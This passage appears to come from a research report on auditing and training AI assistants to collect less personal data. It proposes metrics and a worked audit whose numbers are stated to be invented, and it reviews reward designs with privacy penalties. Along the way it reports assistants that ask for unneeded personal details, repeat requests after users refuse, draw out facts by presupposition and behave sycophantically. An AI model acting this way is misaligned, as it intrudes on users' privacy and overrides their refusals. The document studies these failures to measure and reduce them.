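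InferPriv measures what an assistant passes on, but its labels could also identify facts that an assistant shouldn't request. One advantage is that the labels are the same for every model tested. The deletion search avoids two of their weaknesses. The three models that assigned the labels read each statement alone, so they could miss facts that matter only in combination. No person checked the 624 decisions on which all three agreed, even though they could have made the same mistake.

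The rule against inferring needs is the most debatable choice. Paula's records don't list a need for a refrigerator, so her insulin is labeled irrelevant to the hotel. But insulin often has to stay cold, and the coordinator had asked about special arrangements. By the looser definition used here, a hotel booking without a refrigerator might well be clearly worse. Huang and colleagues respond that the assistant could have asked for a refrigerator without mentioning medication. That is a fair criticism of what the assistant told the hotel, but it doesn't show that the assistant had no use for the information.

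Both methods can therefore classify useful health information as unnecessary, which would exaggerate over-collection. The legal audit by Escher and colleagues suggests that experts could help, since its attorneys could explain why a foreclosure case depends on the homeowner's finances. Experts could write the list before anyone sees the assistant's replies. Researchers could then delete the user's answer to a disputed question, generate the advice again and have the experts compare the two versions without knowing which is which.

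The experts should judge whether a fact is necessary separately from whether it is appropriate to share. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) does this for agents, with one question about whether the fact is needed to complete the task and another about whether it is appropriate to share with a particular recipient through a particular channel.

### Matched tasks for an audit of conversations

An audit could give the assistant two versions of each task. The complete version would include every fact the task needs in the first message, so any request for another personal detail would be over-collection. The incomplete version would leave out one necessary fact to test whether the assistant asks for it.

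M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used a similar construction to train an assistant that writes descriptions for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, and 13.6% without asking. A baseline like this shows how much of the recovery comes from asking rather than guessing.

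Their results also show why an audit should count details instead of questions. Training made each question 22 to 37 words longer and each answer 7 to 10 words longer, which a count of questions would have missed because the number of questions was held roughly constant.

Each simulated user would need a full profile, including personal facts that the task doesn't require. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, the simulated user says to "make a reasonable assumption" when the assistant asks for a detail outside the reference answer. That reply works for a test of clarification, but in a test of over-collection it would reveal to the assistant that the question was unnecessary and give it nothing to collect.

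In an audit, users would respond to requests for information in one of three ways: answering, ignoring the question and repeating what they want, or refusing. The audit should distinguish the last two, which Surfshark's tax test did not do. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of user, including vague, contradictory and mistaken ones. They generally expected the assistant to stop asking and answer once a user refused. They didn't list the facts each request needed, because this was costly and ambiguous. The benchmark can therefore detect when an assistant asks a question too late, but not when it asks for information the request didn't need.

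### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Simulated users make it practical to run thousands of test conversations, but they don't always behave like people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for human users, and were about twice as likely to use polite expressions. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested how closely twelve models reproduced people's attitudes and behaviour in earlier security and privacy studies. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and larger or newer models weren't consistently better.

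Simulators differ in how closely they match real users. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that people disputed an assistant's reply more often when it challenged their position (20.5%) than when it endorsed it (8.2%). One simulator built on a GPT model disputed 27.1% of replies in both cases, while three others disputed challenging replies more often, much as people did.

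Auditors can avoid some of these errors by scripting the simulated user's behaviour. If the simulator always refuses, it doesn't have to predict which real users would refuse. This kind of test is fairly good at showing whether an assistant repeats its requests, but it can't show how often real users would give in.

Researchers should also check that the simulator follows its script. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, had experts agree in advance on what each answer could disclose, then looked for replies that revealed more. It also withheld some facts from the simulator to test whether the simulator would say it didn't know them. Without such checks, a simulator that reveals too much could make an assistant look more intrusive than it is.

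Repeating each conversation matters because the same assistant may ask an unnecessary question on one attempt and not on the next. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve agents five times on each of 936 tasks and recorded whether they sent protected information to the wrong recipient. The share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher over five runs than over one. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 49.4% to 68.7%. The average failure rate per run and the share of tasks with any failure measure different things, so an audit should report both.

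### What to count

The basic measure is the *surplus request rate*, the share of conversations in which the assistant asks for at least one personal detail that the task doesn't need:

$$\text{SRR}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[R_{ij}\setminus N_i\neq\emptyset\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $m$ is the number of runs per task. $N_i$ is the set of details that task $i$ needs, and $R_{ij}$ is the set the assistant requests in run $j$. The bracket is 1 if $R_{ij}$ includes anything outside $N_i$ and 0 otherwise. The rate resembles PrivacyPeek's exposure rate, but it counts requests instead of data received.

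Because the rate treats a question about a favourite colour like one about an HIV diagnosis, the audit also needs a *sensitivity score*. Researchers could give each detail a weight $s_d$ from 1 to 4 and average the total weight of the surplus requests over all conversations:

$$\text{Sensitivity}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \sum_{d\,\in\,R_{ij}\setminus N_i}s_d.$$

Some benchmarks penalize unnecessary questions only as wasted effort. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), for instance, penalizes redundant and unsupported questions, but its measure of effort mainly reflects how much text the assistant produces. Questions could also be weighted by the sensitivity of the information they request, but the weights would be contentious. When Zhou and colleagues asked five people which of two prompts was more private, in over half of cases fewer than four agreed. Researchers should set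 the weights in advance and also publish the unweighted rate.

*Persistence after refusal* is the share of refused surplus requests that the assistant makes again, including in different words. *Loss of help after refusal* is the drop in the share of good answers when users refuse instead of answering. This second measure is most informative when the user's original request contains every necessary fact, because otherwise some loss may be unavoidable.

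Even for a complete request, a loss could mean that the experts left something off the list. To check, researchers can tell the same assistant to answer without asking anything. If its answers are good, it already had enough information, and users who refuse are getting worse help than the assistant could give.

The last measure, *disclosure through presupposition*, counts the surplus facts that users confirm or correct after the assistant assumes them. Assumptions that users leave unchallenged should be counted separately, because silence is weaker evidence. The leakage measure in Kaneko and colleagues' memory study captures the total effect, but it doesn't show which of the assistant's remarks produced it.

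Assistants that act through apps need further checks. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tests separately whether an agent requests access to data it doesn't need, enters details again in an unnecessary sign-up box, and fills in optional personal fields. An agent could pass one of these tests and fail the others.

### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose researchers write 100 tasks and run each version five times with each type of user. That gives 500 conversations per condition. They test three assistants: one that never asks questions, one that asks selectively and one that asks freely. All the results below are invented.

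| Measure | Never asks | Asks selectively | Asks freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus request rate | 0% | 6% | 24% |
| Sensitivity score | 0 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Refused requests that it repeats | None to repeat | 10% | 30% |
| Good answers: complete request, user answers | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Good answers: complete request, user refuses | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Good answers: necessary fact missing, user answers | 35% | 84% | 86% |

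The assistant that asks freely made surplus requests in 120 of the 500 conversations where the user makes a complete request and answers questions. Those 120 conversations contained 150 surplus details: 80 with a weight of 1, 40 with a weight of 2, 20 with a weight of 3 and 10 with a weight of 4. The weights add up to 260, an average of 0.52 across all 500 conversations.

A confidence interval shows how much the 24% might change with a different sample of tasks. Treating all 500 conversations as independent would give a 95% interval of about 20% to 28%. But five runs of one task tend to give similar results, so they provide less information than five separate tasks. M R and colleagues handled a similar problem by grouping results from the same image.

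A simple way to do this is to calculate the rate for each task and use the spread between tasks:

$$\hat{p}\pm1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}=0.24\pm1.96\times\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{100}}\approx0.24\pm0.07.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the overall rate, $s$ is the standard deviation of the 100 task rates (0.35 in this example) and $n$ is the number of tasks. The interval is 17% to 31%, almost twice as wide. Adding tasks would narrow it much more than repeating the same ones.

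Refusing requests for surplus details lowered the overall share of users this assistant helped from 91% to 85%. It made such requests in only 24% of conversations, so the drop within those conversations was probably about 25 points. If the assistant gives good answers 90% of the time when told not to ask anything, most of the drop comes from how it responds to refusal.

The assistant also assumed 60 surplus facts in the 500 conversations, and users confirmed or corrected 20 of them. It therefore obtained four facts per 100 conversations that a count of its questions would miss.

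The assistant that never asks scores perfectly on every privacy measure here, but it gives good answers to only 35% of incomplete requests. Huang and colleagues make the same point about InferPriv, where an assistant can avoid all leaks by saying nothing but then completes no tasks. Of the other two assistants, the one that asks freely gives good answers to slightly more incomplete requests (86% against 84%), but it makes surplus requests four times as often.

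### Testing whether training is the cause

The same audit can help show whether training causes over-collection. In the simplest design, researchers would audit two *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved during training), one from just before preference training and one from just after. Outsiders can do this with the few models whose developers publish such checkpoints, including OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

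Two recent studies of sycophancy used checkpoints of these models and reached different conclusions. Blank, Ying and colleagues traced OLMo 3's sycophancy largely to preference training (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). Yang, Zehr and colleagues concluded that most sycophancy was already present after the model had learned to imitate sample conversations, before preference training began (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026).

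| Measure of sycophancy | Study | OLMo 3 7B, before and after | Tülu 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct multiple-choice answer under pressure | Blank and colleagues | 12% → 32% | Slight fall |
| Drops a correct answer about mathematics or medicine under pressure | Yang and colleagues | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | Yang and colleagues | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
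| Protects the user's self-image | Yang and colleagues | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

OLMo 3's rate more than doubles on one of the first two measures and barely changes on the other, although the measures sound almost identical. The tests used different questions and different forms of pressure. A comparison of over-collection could be just as sensitive to the choice of tasks, so it should include several measures and count presuppositions as well as questions.

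Checkpoints are also limited because a training stage usually changes many things at once, and each stage builds on the one before. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with the dependence on earlier stages by training models along five different paths, including two that apply the same final stages in opposite orders.

Evidence is stronger when an experiment changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. In part of OLMo 3's preference data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred reply and a tiny one wrote every rejected reply. Blank and colleagues trained one copy of OLMo 3 on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The first copy dropped its correct answers 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the second. Since the prompts and replies were identical, the labels must have caused the difference.

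Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 examples, or 0.004% of the dataset, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer. Preference data with no intrusive questions might likewise teach a model to over-collect, although nobody appears to have tested this.

Researchers could test whether the reward causes over-collection by training two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and number of steps. For one copy, the reward model would score each reply as written. For the other, a program would first delete requests for personal information that the task doesn't need, so they couldn't affect the reward. If these requests became more common only in the first copy, the reward for them would be the likely cause. If they increased equally in both, something else would be the cause, as when Meta's model used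 more emojis even though its reward model didn't receive them as input.

Each version would need several training runs, because two copies trained identically can still turn out differently. Testing one copy on thousands more conversations doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Researchers could also vary the weight on approval, as Han and colleagues did with hearts, and check whether surplus requests change with it.

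Testing the effect of people's approval would require a reward that comes from people. Blank and colleagues' result shows what preference training can do, but not what human raters favour, because OLMo 3's labels depended on which model wrote the reply or on a GPT model's judgement.

Experiments on open models also may not explain how commercial assistants behave. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that recent leading models resisted being swayed when users added "right?" to a question, but four open models did not at any published stage of their training. The leading models may have had a training step that the open ones lacked. Developers could settle the question for their own assistants, because they have intermediate checkpoints and can retrain a model with one part of the reward changed.

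## How can training build in data minimization?

Developers could train a model to collect less by lowering its score for every personal detail it requests, with larger deductions for more sensitive details. Nobody appears to have trained an assistant this way yet, but researchers have tested parts of the idea. One group applied a penalty for sensitive disclosures when an agent chose its questions. Another trained models to ask only when a question was worth the user's time, and a third trained models to leave private details out of messages.

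### Putting a price on sensitive details

An unpriced reward favours a question whenever the expected improvement in the answer, $\Delta Q$, exceeds the user's effort, $c$. With a privacy charge, the model should ask only if

$$\Delta Q-c-\mu\sum_{d\in R}s_d>0.$$

Here $R$ is the set of personal details the question requests, $s_d$ is the sensitivity of detail $d$ on a scale from 1 to 4, and $\mu$ is the penalty per unit of sensitivity.

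In the earlier example, a question improved the answer by 0.08 and carried an effort penalty of 0.03, so the model would stop asking once the privacy penalty reached 0.05. The table uses a privacy penalty of 0.02 per unit of sensitivity, with invented sensitivity weights, and assumes that each detail would improve the answer equally.

| Detail requested | Sensitivity | Privacy charge | Net gain | Does the model ask? |
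|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe size | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Occupation | 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Income | 3 | 0.06 | −0.01 | No |
| HIV status | 4 | 0.08 | −0.03 | No |

The penalty doesn't rule out sensitive questions. If knowing the user's HIV status would improve the answer by 0.40, the net gain after the penalty would be 0.29 and the model would ask.

Asking for several details at once saves the user effort, but the full privacy penalty still applies to each detail. A question about a patient's employer would therefore lower the score even if the same message also asked a useful question about their age. AskBench's reward had no such penalty.

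The penalty also has to cover details that the assistant gets without asking. If training penalizes only questions, a model could learn to assume a diagnosis or open the user's medical records instead. And if the penalty applies only when the user answers, it does little to discourage intrusive questions that most people refuse to answer.

Under this objective, more capable models should ask users for less information. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models could often answer well with fewer details, so each extra detail would improve their answers less and be harder to justify.

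A privacy limit can build in data minimization only if it affects the training score. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, define an agent's goal as completing tasks while keeping the total sensitivity of users' disclosures under a cap. Although their simulated users label how sensitive each disclosure is, the researchers did not apply the cap when they automatically refined the agent's instructions. They kept the versions that completed tasks best. A developer who trained a model on task completion alone would also leave privacy out.

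### Choosing questions by price

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, did include a privacy charge. They studied web agents that serve the same person repeatedly, for example by booking flights, choosing restaurants and scheduling meetings. The agent gives each unknown preference $m$ a score:

$$\text{Score}(m)=\hat V(m)-\lambda\,C_{\text{ask}}(m)-\beta\,C_{\text{risk}}(m).$$

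$\hat V(m)$ is the expected benefit of knowing the preference across future tasks, $C_{\text{ask}}$ is the user's effort, and $C_{\text{risk}}$ depends on how sensitive the preference is. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were 0.5 and 0.25. The agent estimates the benefit by working through sample tasks with and without the possible answers, then adjusting for how often it expects such tasks. It stops asking when no remaining question has a positive score or its budget for that interaction runs out.

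The researchers applied these terms when the agent chose a question, not during training. The experiment therefore shows that the terms can limit what an agent collects, but it does not show whether a model can learn to collect less without them.

The test used 180 simulated users with 27 attributes each, about half of which the agent did not know at first. Some attributes, such as a favourite colour, affected no task. The simulated users refused every highly sensitive question, and refused questions still counted towards the effort penalty. The table shows averages over ten tasks. Net benefit is the total quality of the agent's choices minus the penalties for effort and disclosure risk.

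| How the agent chose questions | Questions asked | Unhelpful questions | Disclosure risk | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked nothing | 0 | – | 0 | 6.29 |
| Asked everything | 13.5 | 73% | 1.428 | 4.92 |
| Let a language model rank what was worth knowing | 11.3 | 74% | 0.883 | 5.63 |
| Considered only the current task | 2.0 | 31% | 0 | 6.66 |
| Considered future tasks, with both costs | 3.7 | 39% | 0.058 | 6.76 |

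Following the language model's ranking was worse than asking nothing. The agent that used it collected every irrelevant attribute it didn't already know, partly because it kept going down the list for as long as its budget allowed. But the ranking was also poor. When Wang and colleagues limited that agent to about the same total effort as the priced agent, its disclosure risk was still almost six times as high.

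Without the effort penalty, the agent asked 1.79 times as many questions and its net benefit fell by 0.257. Without the risk penalty, disclosure risk rose from 0.058 to 0.092, while the quality of the agent's choices changed by only 0.007. The risk penalty had therefore cut disclosure risk by over a third with almost no effect on the tasks. But because the simulated users refused all highly sensitive questions, these figures cover only less sensitive disclosures and don't show how well a penalty would protect something like a diagnosis.

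### The trouble with "useful later"

An agent that considers future tasks can have reason to collect details that the current one doesn't need. In the researchers' example, asking for a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and improves each later flight booking by 0.05. After four flights the benefit is 0.20, which exceeds the penalty, so the agent may ask about seats while booking a hotel, even though the hotel booking doesn't need that information. Purpose limitation exists partly to stop organisations from collecting data because it might be useful one day.

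An approach that considered only the current task avoided this problem and had no measured disclosure risk. Its net benefit was just 0.09 lower over ten tasks, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap grew over 20 tasks, so regular users could lose more benefit.

An agent could get much of the benefit of both approaches by waiting to ask about a preference until a task calls for it. Some preferences are worth asking about only if they will be used repeatedly. The researchers calculated an ideal strategy that knew each user's answers and future tasks, and it never needed to ask about these preferences before a task first called for them. Their agent obtained 159 such preferences over 20 tasks, 92 of them before any task had used them. It could instead have asked about seats, for example, during the first flight booking,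 when the user could see why the question mattered.

### A cost that grows with each question

Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained an effort cost into the model itself. Their models talk to people who believe health misinformation, and at each turn either ask a question or give a final correction. The reward favours asking when

$$R_{\text{future}}-R_{\text{now}}>c\,n,$$

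where $R_{\text{now}}$ is the quality of a correction given immediately, $R_{\text{future}}$ is the expected quality after another question, $n$ is the number of questions asked, and $c$ is a fixed cost. If $c$ is 0.01, asking has to improve the correction by more than 0.01 when $n$ is 1 and by more than 0.04 when $n$ is 4.

The researchers trained three small models on sample conversations, then with reinforcement learning that compared asking a question with answering at the same point in a conversation. GPT-4o-mini simulated users who differed in health literacy and in how firmly they held their beliefs. The trained models used about 30% fewer turns than a version that asked a fixed set of questions, and their corrections scored slightly higher on all three test datasets. Training can therefore reduce questioning without making answers less useful, at least with simulated users.

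But the penalty depends only on the number of questions, so "What have you heard about this vaccine?" and "Are you HIV-positive?" count the same. The rising penalty could even favour the second question, because a model that must limit its questions benefits from starting with the most revealing one. It could also request several details in one message and be penalized for only one question.

### Training a model what to share

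The closest work to training a model in data minimization concerns what the model tells other people. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to write messages that include the details a task requires and leave out those that would be inappropriate to share. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives a fuller account of the method.

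GPT-4 generated 729 examples in areas such as healthcare, finance and friendship. Each contained a task, a mix of personal details, and hidden labels marking details as required or restricted. In an event booking, for example, the required details might be a name, a date and the number of guests, while medical history and personal finances were restricted.

The model first had to reason about whether sharing each detail was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. It then wrote the message, and a program searched the message for keywords. If the response followed the required format, its reward was

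$$R=\frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|}-\frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|},$$

where $A$ is the set of required keywords, $D$ is the set of restricted ones, and "present" marks those in the message. A response in the wrong format scored −1. Saying nothing scored zero, so a model couldn't do well just by withholding everything.

The researchers trained on 590 of the examples and kept 73 for the final test. The table shows the share of test messages that met each standard before and after training.

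| Model | Included all required details | Left out all restricted details | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.3% → 82.8% | 38.8% → 89.1% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5% → 67.2% | 46.9% → 75.0% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.2% → 64.1% | 51.6% → 78.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate, human-annotated benchmark of agents' actions. The share of helpful responses that leaked sensitive information fell from 52.1% to 29.6% for Mistral and from 51.2% to 34.4% for the larger Qwen model. Without training, prompting the models for the same reasoning reduced the share only to 46.6% and 44.4%.

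Other evidence suggests prompting is unreliable. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, quotes researchers who found that privacy-conscious prompts made models share everything or nothing. Prompts may work better when they name the details to avoid, as Kaneko and colleagues' instruction for assistants with memory did.

Developers can combine this kind of training with checks outside the model. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* presents the training as complementary to PrivacyChecker, a module developers can add to an agent. Li and Xu's program for rewriting tool calls is another outside check.

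### From sharing to asking

Lan and colleagues' models already have the user's details and only decide which to pass on. To teach a model what to request, a developer would have to leave those details out of the prompt and give them to a simulated user. The model would then have to decide whether it needed a detail before seeing it.

The reward would need to change too. In Lan's formula, the penalty for a restricted detail shrinks as the list of restricted details grows. Suppose a task has three required details and ten restricted ones, with one keyword each. A message with all three required details and one restricted detail, the user's medical history, scores 0.90, while a message that omits one required detail but leaks nothing scores 0.67. An assistant could ask about an almost unlimited number of unneeded details, so a fixed penalty for each one would work better than a penalty that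 depends on the length of the list.

Keyword matching would also miss many requests. An assistant can find out whether a user has diabetes by asking "Do you take insulin?" or by writing as if the user does. A person or another model would have to judge what information the assistant was seeking in each message.

The training tasks would have to include requests that already contain everything the assistant needs. Zhao and colleagues' training on missing details included no such requests, and their model began asking questions even when users' requests were clear. For a complete request, the reward should depend on the quality of the answer and should be reduced for any further detail the assistant asks for.

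Lan's reasoning step might apply to questions with little change. Before asking one, the model could work out whether each detail is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to request.

### How a reward can favour surplus

A reward can encourage a model to include too much even when a program checks every answer perfectly. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues found this in *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), an experiment on authorization policies, the rules that allow or block an agent's actions. The result is analogous to over-collection, though the model didn't ask anyone for personal data.

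The researchers showed a small model a request with ten features, such as the tool an agent wanted to use and where it wanted to send a file. They also gave it the policy's decision and asked which features had forced it. An answer was *sufficient* if those features guaranteed the decision whatever the others were, and *minimal* if dropping any of them would break that guarantee. This is roughly like having enough information to help a user and nothing extra. The policy covered only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could check both properties exactly.

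The first reward gave more weight to sufficiency and covering the relevant features than to minimality and precision. After 25 training steps, the average reward had risen slightly, but the share of exactly minimal answers had fallen from 58% to 33%, and the average number of surplus features had risen from 0.5 to 2.0.

The way the reward is calculated explains why. Suppose a decision has only one minimal explanation, with three features. If the model names exactly those three without testing altered requests, it scores 1.00. Adding an extra feature lowers the score to 0.76, but leaving out a needed one lowers it to 0.47. A model that isn't sure which features matter can therefore do better by including extra ones to be safe.

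Arunkumar and colleagues then made exact minimality worth half of the total reward and deducted points for each surplus feature. In the same example, the answer with one extra feature would score 0.41. But the model gave an exactly minimal answer on 56% of new requests, compared with 53% before this training. A second run, which started from another copy of the model, ended at 6%. The new reward removed the incentive to add features but didn't reliably teach the model which ones to leave out.

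Another of their results suggests that minimality may be harder to transfer than sufficiency. They trained a copy of the model to imitate an algorithm that removes unneeded features one at a time. It gave minimal answers 92% of the time on the policy it had trained on. On three unfamiliar policies, 94% of its answers were sufficient, but only 48% were minimal. If the same happens with personal data, a model could learn to get enough information for new kinds of tasks but still collect more than it needs.

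The analogy is limited because the experiment used one small model and few training runs. But many rewards for assistants have a similar imbalance, since a missing fact can ruin an answer while an unnecessary question brings little or no penalty.

### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

If an agent's objective treats privacy loss only as a penalty to weigh against benefits, a large enough benefit can justify taking any information. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that act on their own initiative, that authorization must instead be a firm limit. Their objective first rules out every action the user hasn't authorized. It then weighs the benefits of the remaining actions against separate penalties for interrupting users, questioning them and reducing their privacy.

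Under this rule, an agent may ask for permission to open a private account, but can't open it just because the contents would be useful. Permission requires a verifiable act of consent. The agent can't infer it from the user's behaviour, so a user who doesn't challenge a presupposition hasn't given permission.

Tang and colleagues also include a total budget for each kind of cost. Such a budget could stop an assistant with memory from building a detailed profile through many requests that each seem worthwhile.

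### Who decides what counts as sensitive?

Wang and colleagues labelled each attribute as low, medium or high in sensitivity, but users would disagree about many of those labels. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects, and that list could serve as a starting point. Tang and colleagues recommend fixing the weights in advance or reporting each cost separately, so that nobody can adjust the weights afterwards to get a better result.

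Developers have a conflict of interest in setting the training penalty for disclosure. The six that King and colleagues studied all appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, so a low penalty could give them more data. Publishing how heavily training weighs disclosure would let outsiders object.

The right weight also depends on who receives the information. People may expect to tell a hospital's assistant about a diagnosis but not a chatbot that shares data with advertisers. A developer could multiply each weight by the risk of exposure, as Li and Xu did for tool calls.

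Lan suggests letting users and organisations customize the lists of restricted details. But a very specific setting can reveal the fact it protects. For example, asking an assistant to avoid only HIV hints at the user's HIV status, just as refusals revealed information in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations. A setting that covers all health questions would reveal less.

Penalizing each question separately can also fail to account for what the answers reveal together. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a population whose preferences fall into two groups. In their model, the best strategy is to infer the user's group from a few answers, then predict their other preferences from it. A travel assistant could ask someone to choose between pairs of activities and learn roughly how much money they have, even if they would rather not say. To penalize this, a developer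 would have to measure what the assistant can infer after the conversation, as Kaneko and colleagues did with their leakage measure.

### When asking less does harm

A privacy penalty could stop a medical assistant from asking questions that protect patients. Suppose one user in fifty is pregnant, and a medicine would be dangerous for her. If dangerous advice counts only as one wrong answer, asking about pregnancy raises average quality by at most 0.02. An effort penalty of 0.03 would outweigh that gain even without a privacy penalty. If dangerous advice counts ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the gain rises to 0.20, and the model would ask even with a privacy penalty of 0.08 added to the effort penalty.

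Developers could also waive the penalty for details that medical experts have marked as necessary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes no exception for sensitive details a task requires. But with a full waiver, training would not reward a model for finding a less intrusive way to help. Instead of asking whether a user is pregnant, the model could often warn her not to take the medicine if she might be, which protects her without any disclosure. A small penalty on necessary details would encourage such warnings, though users could easily overlook a long list of them.

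Asking too little can also be unfair. Park and colleagues point out that an assistant fills gaps with guesses that tend to suit the majority. In their model, a user gains one point for each preference the assistant gets right without asking. Suppose each user has ten preferences, 80% of users belong to one group, and each preference has a 10% chance of differing from the group's usual choice.

| Users | Average score with no questions | Average score with one question |
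|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Minority group | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Everyone | 7.40 | 7.38 |

A model trained to maximize the average result across users would ask nothing, even though one question would greatly help the minority with unusual needs. Any privacy penalty would strengthen that tendency, so developers who add one should check the results for those users as well as the average.

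### What developers have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made general commitments to privacy. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, includes a commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". OpenAI has since revised the document. In an archived notice, Anthropic explains how it protects people's privacy when it collects training data, and says that its models are "specifically trained to respect privacy" through a constitution, a set of written principles that guides their training.

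Neither commitment specifies when an assistant may ask users about themselves. The businesses that deploy a model can influence what it asks. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow the Spec along with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A rule about personal questions would therefore have to state whether a business can override it.

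A more specific rule might require an assistant to request only details that could change its answer, explain why it needs them and accept a refusal. Developers could train a model on such a rule by having another model judge whether each reply follows it. But the judge would have to identify which details the task needed, and GPT-4.1 did this poorly when Zhou and colleagues tested it on legal questions.
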